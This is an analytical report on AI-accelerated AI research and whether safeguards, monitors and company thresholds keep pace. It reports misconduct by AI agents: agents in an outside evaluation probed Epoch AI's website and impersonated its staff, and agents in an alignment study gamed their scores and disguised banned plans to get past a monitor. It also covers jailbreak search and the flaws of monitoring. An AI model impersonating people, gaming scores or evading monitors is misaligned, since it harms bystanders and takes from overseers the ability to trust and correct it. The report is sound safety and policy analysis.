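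Outside evaluations also continued to affect bystanders. On 13 November, Epoch AI reported three events in October in which agents in an alignment evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff. The agents accessed no private data.

### Did AI-assisted development cause the lag?

These incidents show that some protections lagged behind the capability of unreleased models. The clearest evidence comes from OpenAI, where environments and controls that had been adequate for weaker models failed with more capable and persistent ones. In July, OpenAI said the main lesson was that safety and security need to "keep pace with rapidly advancing capabilities" (quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin, 2026).

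The incidents Anthropic disclosed in July are weaker evidence of such a lag. The models did not have to break out of anything to get online, so a much less capable model could have done the same. Capability mattered once they were online, because a weaker model might not have been able to enter a real company's systems.

The number of published incidents is a poor guide to whether the problem is getting worse. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 13 from Mythos Preview's system card and one from Opus 4.6's, but Anthropic may have looked harder at the newer model or disclosed more about it. METR cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not catch or report.

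None of this shows that AI help with development caused the lag. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview's gains were above the earlier trend but came from factors other than AI-accelerated research, though this is the company's own judgement about one model. METR later found that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration, but that finding applies to October and does not show that AI caused the jump to Mythos Preview.

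Blaming AI help for a particular incident requires evidence that the protections would have been ready if development had gone more slowly. Suppose a model gains a dangerous ability after a year of work that AI made 1.2 times as fast. Without AI, the same work would have taken 14.4 months, giving the developer about ten more weeks to prepare. Those weeks help only if the developer uses them to strengthen its protections. OpenAI made many of its changes in response to the breach, so slower development might only have postponed the breach.

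In April, the number of agents at work at Anthropic had outgrown the company's access controls and monitoring, which suggests another way AI-assisted development can weaken protections. This can happen even at a laboratory where AI has not sped up capability growth, because the strain comes from the amount of work the agents do.

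## Safeguards improved with AI help

The strongest reply to the worry about static safeguards is that a laboratory can use its AI agents to improve its safeguards as well as to build its next model. If AI designs better misuse filters, fixes flaws in model behavior and finds bugs in code, the safeguards can improve along with the models, and a developer does not have to rely on a safety margin measured months ago.

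For the reply to succeed, protection must improve at least as fast as the capability it guards against, and the developer must verify each improvement in time. Let C(t) be the capability that a safeguard has to stop at time t, P(t) the highest capability that its newest version could stop, and V the time needed to verify a new version. The developer can rely only on versions that have passed, so the safeguard holds while

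P(t − V) > C(t)

Suppose the newest version could stop twice the present capability. The table shows how long the safeguard would hold at some illustrative rates.

| Case | Capability doubles every | Protection doubles every | Time to verify | Safeguard holds for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody improves the safeguard | 4 months | Never | 2 months | 4 months |
| AI improves the safeguard | 4 months | 5 months | 2 months | 12 months |
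| AI makes both sides twice as fast | 2 months | 2.5 months | 2 months | 2 months |
| AI also halves the time to verify | 2 months | 2.5 months | 1 month | 6 months |

In the second case, protection improves slightly too slowly, but the improvements still triple how long the safeguard lasts. In the third, the improvements don't help, because capability overtakes the current version just as the developer finishes verifying it, and no later version is ready in time. Faster work on safeguards therefore helps little if verification stays slow.

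Nobody measures real safeguards by how much capability they could stop. Developers report error rates for filters and benchmark scores for behaviour, and neither converts neatly into that measure.

### Probes for Gemini

A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's internal activity to detect harmful requests. The model computes this activity anyway, so running a probe costs much less than having a second language model check every request. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built to detect requests for help with hacking. The best ones were about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

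Long prompts were the main difficulty. One existing type of probe, trained on short prompts, missed 88% of attacks buried in very long ones. Starting from this probe, AlphaEvolve, Google's code-improving agent, tried about 2,500 designs. The final design missed fewer than 5% of the long attacks. Its overall error was 2.5%, down from 3.5%, on a measure that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The search closed about half the gap between the starting probe and the best performance the researchers thought possible. The best human designs did about equally well.

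The improvement was also uneven. The starting probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's protections, while AlphaEvolve's final design missed 11.3%. The score AlphaEvolve was optimizing did not include jailbreaks, so a developer who watched only that score would have seen steady progress while the probe got worse at catching them.

Kramár and colleagues therefore advise tracking measures that the search does not optimise and building test environments that can withstand "intense optimization pressure". Some of AlphaEvolve's early gains probably came from lucky random starting points, and the final designs improved less on new data than they had during the search. In a related project, the researchers used AlphaEvolve to write jailbreaks to test their filters. It sometimes made the prompts so long that they crashed the servers, because the scoring program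 counted a missing reply as a successful attack. Finding and fixing such problems took several rounds of work, which reduces the time saved by automating the search.

Google has used the findings in probes that now protect Gemini's users. But the techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence, and the jailbreak project shows that the same kind of AI search can help these attackers.

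### Automated alignment researchers

Anthropic's weak-to-strong project gave agents one research problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to mitigate ten known faults in model behavior, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, applied each one to a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and received a score based on three to five benchmarks.

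The score on each benchmark is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closes. The researchers combined these shares with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. A method that closes 40% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another scores 20%, while one that closes 50% on the first and none on the second scores zero. The agents never saw the test questions and were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general ability.

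For all ten faults, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark hidden from the agents. The methods chosen for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The methods reduced the faults but did not eliminate them. On sycophancy, for example, the full system closed between 23% and 29% of the gap in two comparisons.

The study also collected ideas from 28 human safety researchers for seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the agents, because each person had up to eight hours to propose an idea and could not revise it after seeing a result. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so luck probably raised it. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest.

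A smaller experiment is more relevant to whether safeguards can keep up with new models. In about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data on an early checkpoint of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The checkpoint had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, brought the checkpoint to 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

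This suggests that a current model can help repair its successor within days. But Sonnet 5 had used the audit score to guide its search, so the 65% probably overstates the improvement somewhat. The audit also covered only the ten faults, and the researchers did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Which side improves faster

None of these results compares how fast protection and capability are advancing. Chan and colleagues, who propose ways to measure the automation of AI research, note that existing data do not show whether automation speeds up capability more than safety.

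Claude now checks proposed changes to Anthropic's code for bugs and security flaws before they merge. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service. The company's engineers had missed these bugs, so the review adds protection. But the typical engineer now merges eight times as much code as in 2024. If each line were as likely as before to contain a serious bug, and people caught the same proportion, roughly eight times as many serious bugs would get past them. Automated review that caught a third of those would still leave more than five times as many as in 2024 (8 × 2/3). It would have to catch seven out of eight to keep the number constant. Claude may write fewer serious bugs per line than people did, which would lower the proportion it has to catch.

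Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that safety work received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026. The share was higher for AI-driven research, at about 12%. Soni reports that Anthropic calls these figures conservative because when work helped safety and capability equally, the company counted it as capability work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also points out that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power.

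Even a precise share would measure effort, not progress. A filter may need far less computing than the model it protects, so 6% could be plenty or far too little, and one week of data is too little to show a trend. A developer can change the share if protection falls behind. IFP, a policy research organisation, proposes incentives to move resources out of automated research that poses severe risks once that research exceeds a set threshold. Some of those resources would go to making further automation safer.

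Chen and colleagues think money alone may not be enough because some tests take too long. Their agents could try many ideas because each training run took half an hour, but harder faults may appear only after a model has worked by itself for days. If each of the 150 attempts needed a three-day test, five agents working in parallel would take 90 days instead of two. Capability research usually gets feedback sooner, so alignment could keep improving and still fall behind. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which ideas will work, so that developers run the long tests only on the most promising ones. A predictor that halved the number of tests would still leave 45 days of testing.

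### Judging whether a safeguard is adequate

Most successes so far involve tasks where experts can agree on whether an answer is right. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls these crisp tasks. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, and human judgement is also systematically wrong on some of them. Deciding whether a new model is safe enough to deploy is a fuzzy task, because researchers cannot safely test the model in a dangerous situation. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal about the real risk.

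Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AISI argue that AI could get this judgement badly wrong even without trying to sabotage the research. Training on human approval teaches a model to produce work that looks right to reviewers, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones reviewers miss. AI may also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name the file for a scheming test "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

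Combining results is also difficult because studies can share errors. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance that all ten are wrong would be about 6 in a million. But if all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and its being false would make them all wrong, the chance is at least 10%. Ten more studies based on the same assumption would not bring the chance below 10%. Agents can produce such studies much faster than people can, and may share more hidden assumptions because they have the same weights and training data.

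This argument is about future systems and isn't based on measurements of current ones. It also applies to some safeguards more than others. A team can attack a misuse filter and count how many attacks get through, so the team is likely to notice a bad filter. The argument is strongest for the claim that a model has no hidden goals, which is much harder to test.

Automated safety research can therefore begin with tasks that have a clear measure of success. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for methods that do well on them, and people refine the results. People would still have to notice new faults, but AI could then help turn a few examples of a fault into a realistic test, which would give the agents a score to improve.

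For fuzzy tasks, Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train AI to judge well. Developers could train it on similar tasks that are easier to check and hope that the skill carries over. They could also break a hard judgement into smaller ones, for example by having two AI systems debate a claim until a person has to settle only one decisive point. Neither approach is ready, because someone must be able to recognise good work on the hard task to confirm that the skill has carried over, and current debate methods have no satisfactory way to combine pieces of evidence that share assumptions.

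### Who checks the work

AI already does most of the checking at Anthropic. According to Mint, people there read about 50 agent runs each week, drawn from about 100,000 flagged transcripts. If the automated review that narrows these down wrongly dismissed one transcript in 1,000, it would miss about 100 a week, twice as many as people read. Hiring more reviewers would help only if the system sent them the right cases.

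The agents in the alignment study also produced far more methods than people could check by repeating the experiments. Each of the 1,601 methods came with a short paper, which the agent had to write before seeing any results so that it could not adjust its explanation afterwards. Reading them all at an hour each would take one person about 40 working weeks.

AI therefore did the checking. The agents, the monitor that read their code and the reviewer that confirmed suspected cheating all ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The reviewer confirmed cheating in 39 cases, or 2.4%. Most involved resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but some agents disguised banned plans to get them past the monitor. No cheating entry became one of the reported methods. However, the 2.4% includes only cheating that Opus 4.8 recognised in the work of other copies of itself, so it would leave out any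 trick that all the copies failed to see as cheating.

The hidden benchmarks offer some protection because they can expose a method that only looks good to Claude, but they offer less against faults that nobody has thought to test. If models build their successors with little human involvement, rare faults could become more common with each generation. The Decoder reports that Anthropic is least certain about whether alignment can be solved in that case.

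Developers could use a model from another company as the checker, which would at least avoid identical weights. They could also reduce the amount people have to read. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new experiments that capture its lessons. A second agent would then try to predict the original findings from these experiments alone, and the accuracy of its predictions would measure the quality of the summary. People could examine a handful of experiments much more closely than thousands of papers. But if the original findings shared a mistaken assumption, a perfect summary would preserve it.

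## Rules tied to the pace of development

A capability threshold applies once a model scores high enough, and most release rules apply once a model goes public. A few newer rules apply when AI research speeds up. They address what weakens static safeguards, because faster capability growth can shorten several safety margins at once, including those for harms that nobody is testing for. But a company can measure speed only over a period of time, and part of the growth has already happened by the end of that period.

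### Three companies' thresholds

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its Responsible Scaling Policy in October 2024. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels, one for models that could fully automate entry-level research work and one for models that could dramatically speed up AI progress. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". The current policy no longer includes the lower level.

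Under the version in force since July, Anthropic reaches the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also reaches the threshold if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which requires three things:

1. Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and also at twice the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three model generations.
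2. The automation of research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
3. The trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic's pace can be double its historical best but less than double what it would be today without AI. METR's central figures, for example, imply a pace twice the earlier rate but only about 1.7 times the rate without AI.

The July revision settled the opposite case. Suppose ideas have become so hard to find that progress without AI would fall to half its old rate, and AI makes up the loss exactly. AI would then be doubling the pace, but the overall rate would not change. Anthropic would not count this as reaching the threshold, because the trend might continue. That is reasonable for a rule about acceleration, since testing schedules stay as adequate as they were if the rate is constant. But it means that agents with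 access to sensitive code and models could do most of the company's research without triggering the rule.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers, compared with how they worked in 2024, as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it can fully automate AI research. Either of two signs would show this. One is a research agent better than human scientists, and the other is a generation of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

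One level in Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework covered models that could accelerate AI development, or already had, to a pace substantially faster than historical rates. The framework gave no number for how much faster. Another level covered models that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (February 2025) |
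|---|---|---|---|
| Speed that counts | Twice the earlier pace | Five times the 2024 pace | "Substantially" above historical rates |
| Must the speed-up have happened? | No, an expectation is enough | Yes, unless a superhuman research agent appears first | No, a model's ability to cause it is enough |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | The company |
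| What follows | Stronger security, logging, alignment tests and outside review | At Critical, a halt to further development until suitable safeguard standards exist | Stricter security and a review of deployment |

OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, so its levels may change. As written, the Critical level has the toughest consequence, a halt to development until protections meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that the framework never defines which protections would meet that standard, so OpenAI would have to set the conditions for ending its own halt.

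The High level has a different weakness, because it compares AI help with a human assistant's. OpenAI's figures on how long its agents run do not show whether the agents help as much as a good engineer would.

### How long a crossing can go unnoticed

OpenAI's speed criterion would confirm very late that the threshold had been crossed. The company could confirm a sustained fivefold pace only after three months, which at that pace would bring as much progress as 15 months at the 2024 rate. A superhuman research agent might appear sooner, but OpenAI's critic points out that the framework gives no criterion for distinguishing one from existing systems that already beat people at narrow tasks.

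A doubling of pace is harder to detect than a fivefold rise. Anthropic's capability index grew by about 15.5 points a year before the acceleration, so a doubled pace adds about 1.3 extra points a month. If new models typically land within 4 points of the trend line, the extra growth takes about three months to reach 4 points and six months to reach 8. During a six-month wait for clear proof, the index would therefore rise by about as much as it used to in a year.

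Estimates of the speed-up at Anthropic rose quickly as newer models entered the data. According to thezvi, the system card for Opus 5.5 gave a figure of 1.5 or more, and METR's estimate about six weeks later was 1.9. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of one paragraph in Anthropic's stock market filings, which show how the company's view changed. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before. On 10 November, it announced that it had met its threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones. In the system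 card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain.

If Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, as METR finds plausible, the determination came at least 118 days after the crossing. At double its earlier pace, the company would have made as much progress in those 118 days as it previously made in nearly eight months. According to Zinner, however, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by 15 July. If they are right, the delay was shorter, or Anthropic made its determination before crossing the threshold.

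The best feature of Anthropic's wording is that it allows an expectation to count. A forecast can trigger protections before the faster models exist, while a benchmark trend appears only after the research behind it is finished. But outsiders can't judge the forecast, because Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when. The material it removed from METR's public assessment also includes its forecasts for future models.

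Google DeepMind's wording could also give early warning, because it covers a model that can cause the acceleration. The company's alert thresholds add a further margin. But the rule gives no number, so two people with the same data could reasonably disagree about whether progress was "substantially" faster.

### What Anthropic does at the threshold

Meeting the threshold triggers several plans at Anthropic but does not by itself require a pause. The company plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the records for security threats, suspicious behaviour by insiders (people or models) and training that departs from its published principles for Claude. It also plans systematic alignment assessments and internal attack testing that finds more jailbreaks than all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Finally, it plans ambitious research projects on security against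 the world's best-equipped attackers, the first of which it had launched by April 2026.

Much of this would be more useful before the threshold than after it. Complete logs, for example, help investigators find out when agents' behavior changed, but only if logging began before then. Anthropic concedes in the policy that it might be sensible to have earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding protections, but it has not set any.

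Reaching the threshold also triggers review by outsiders, who are not allowed to have a financial interest in the company. They receive a Risk Report within a week of Anthropic's board receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly. This process is too slow to provide quick warnings. METR reviewed the August report as part of a larger study. The review came out on 5 November and covered the models as of 15 July, 113 days earlier.

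Until 2026 the policy had a stronger consequence. Under the 2025 version, Anthropic could deploy or store a model only if it was far enough below the relevant thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the promise to pause whenever safeguards fell behind. The current policy requires a delay in two situations:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
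- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic must then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither situation applies in a close race with a rival whose protections are weak or unknown, which is also when Anthropic would face the most pressure to continue. It could still pause, and the policy says it would strongly consider doing so.

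UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic is considering updating the policy again to preserve human control over the development of frontier models. The company does not currently expect that it could safely let Claude design and build its successors without meaningful human oversight. It also warns that AI could speed up model development until it outpaces the company's ability to build and test suitable protections.

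### Limits that do not depend on measuring speed

Some rules slow the feedback loop without anyone having to detect an acceleration first. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic may lengthen its own over time.

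A fixed wait has little effect when model generations are long, but its effect grows as they get shorter. The table assumes that the wait adds its full length to each generation.

| Time per generation without a wait | With 14 days added | With 60 days added | With 90 days added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 8% longer | 33% longer | 50% longer |
| 30 days | 47% longer | 3 times as long | 4 times as long |
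| Close to zero | At most 26 generations a year | At most 6 a year | At most 4 a year |

The rule therefore tightens automatically as the feedback loop speeds up, unlike a calendar-based testing rule. It guards against an extreme feedback loop better than against today's pace, since a 14-day wait adds little to a six-month cycle. Its effect also depends on what counts as a new model, because the wait would rarely begin if a company could treat a steady series of small updates as one existing model. Older models can keep working on successors during the wait, and the rule does not limit the size of each improvement.

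Anthropic has also delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says that no safety incident prompted the delay, and that it gave the company time to move staff to security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That count comes from the company and does not show how serious the issues were.

OpenAI proposed another kind of limit in September 2026, under which a developer would need a safety case to continue a frontier training run, so more runs would require more cases. It is harder to decide how often to repeat the case within a run. If capability doubles every four months, a case made only at the start of a 90-day run has to cover growth of about 68%. If the developer repeats the case every 30 days, each one has to cover only about 19%. However, OpenAI treats rigorous cases as an aspiration,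 so the proposal is not yet a firm requirement.

Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within a company with access like that of its employees, could shorten the delay between a change inside the company and an outside judgement about it. Anthropic committed to the arrangement in September and has since begun working with some. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. He now proposes writing embedded evaluators into law, alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on the speed of self-improvement, and rules on the pace of the frontier as a whole.

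METR's study at Anthropic was a separate project, according to a statement by Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat. It took 11 weeks and ended with a report, whereas an embedded evaluator could see a surprising test score in the same week as the staff. The usefulness of an early warning would depend on whom the evaluator may tell and whether anyone outside the company can act on it.

All of these proposals would work better with regular data. In their October paper for RAND, Sarma and colleagues look for government policies that would work well whether AI progress is fast or slow. They find no systematic reporting on three quantities: the automation share, the computing power used for experiments that AI directs, and how much of a model's improvement comes from ideas that AI generated. Anthropic's September figures begin to cover the first two. The third would be the most informative about feedback,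 since a company can automate all its coding and still rely on people for every important idea.

### What the law requires between releases

The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model passing a set amount of training compute, or of the developer learning that it will. As with Anthropic's threshold, an expectation is enough to trigger the rule. But the rule relies on a count of training operations, which becomes less reliable as algorithms improve, and it measures the size of one model rather than the speed of research.

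The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, addresses changes after release more directly. Signatories must update their report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting its risks no longer holds, for instance because new tools or further training have made the model more capable. They must also send an update on their most capable models on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions, however fast capability is growing.

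California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework that addresses catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and to review it at least once a year. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, a developer must publish a report on it. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, which helps with problems that someone has already noticed.

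Faster research does not trigger any of these duties. California's quarterly summaries come closest to covering the period between releases, but they summarize assessments the company has already made, so a company that has not reassessed its internal models has little to report.

Whether a company's commitments are legally binding also depends on which document it uses to comply. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under the law, but Anthropic and OpenAI both have compliance documents separate from their main safety policies. OpenAI (2026) says its Frontier Governance Framework applies relevant parts of its approach to legal requirements in California and the EU, while its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond those requirements. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and uses other documents to address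 legal requirements that exceed or differ from it. Nathan Calvin, quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, complains that Anthropic's compliance framework contains nothing binding on internal deployment. If he is right, a regulator might be unable to enforce the company's most relevant promises about AI research.

Federal law could strengthen or weaken these rules. A leaked draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress would have replaced significant parts of state law with federal rules. thezvi found it stronger than an earlier bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing no bill.

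### Objections

A company that reports on its own acceleration can delay bad news. A critic of OpenAI notes that self-improvement was the only tracked risk in the GPT-5.5 system card that no outside organisation had evaluated, though outsiders had tested biology, hacking and sandbagging. After the Hugging Face breach, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network raised a similar doubt, asking OpenAI to explain how its Critical threshold for hacking worked if the attack had not crossed it (Fortune, 2026).

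Self-assessment can also go wrong without any intent to conceal. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that its argument for low risk overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI research was fully automated. METR later found such acceleration, driven mostly by AI assisting people. Anthropic did declare its own threshold met, which counts against the suspicion of concealment, but it did so while preparing to sell shares. Companies can be liable for misleading statements in a prospectus, so the filing may have prompted more candour than a voluntary policy would have. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

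Competition weakens any rule that one company adopts alone. OpenAI had promised not to release a model above medium risk, but Fortune (2025) reports that it later said it might release even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The gap between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends roughly indicates how much the company will do on its own. A law could impose the longer wait on every developer in its jurisdiction, but it would not bind developers elsewhere, and it might favor the companies already ahead. That possible advantage is a good reason to be cautious about rules that leading developers propose, but not to reject speed limits in general.

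Publishing the evidence could defeat the purpose if it teaches rivals how to speed up. METR reports that Anthropic gave this reason for its redactions. But a company can share evidence without publishing it. Anthropic's policy requires it to show unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, and outside reviewers can read sensitive material under confidentiality rules. thezvi supports a proposal that Congress subpoena the company, and thinks legislators should see METR's full report. The public still couldn't check the reasoning, but these readers would make it harder for a company to use trade secrets as a reason to conceal that it had crossed a threshold.

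The last objection is that a noisy signal could halt useful work unnecessarily. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate for Anthropic depends heavily on how one analyses the benchmarks. Even with one fixed method, METR's confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 implies a standard error of roughly 0.33. With that error, the estimate would come out at 2 or more about 18% of the time if the true speed-up were 1.7, and below 2 equally often if it were 2.3. Raising the trigger would reduce false alarms but increase missed crossings.

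The strength of evidence a rule needs depends on what the rule requires. Fuller logging, earlier capability tests and closer review of agents' permissions cost little if the alarm is false, so a company could require them when AI speeds up development by an estimated factor of 1.3 or 1.5. Stopping a frontier training run is far more expensive and needs better evidence, such as agreement between several measures or confirmation by an outside evaluator. Current thresholds make little use of such graduated requirements.
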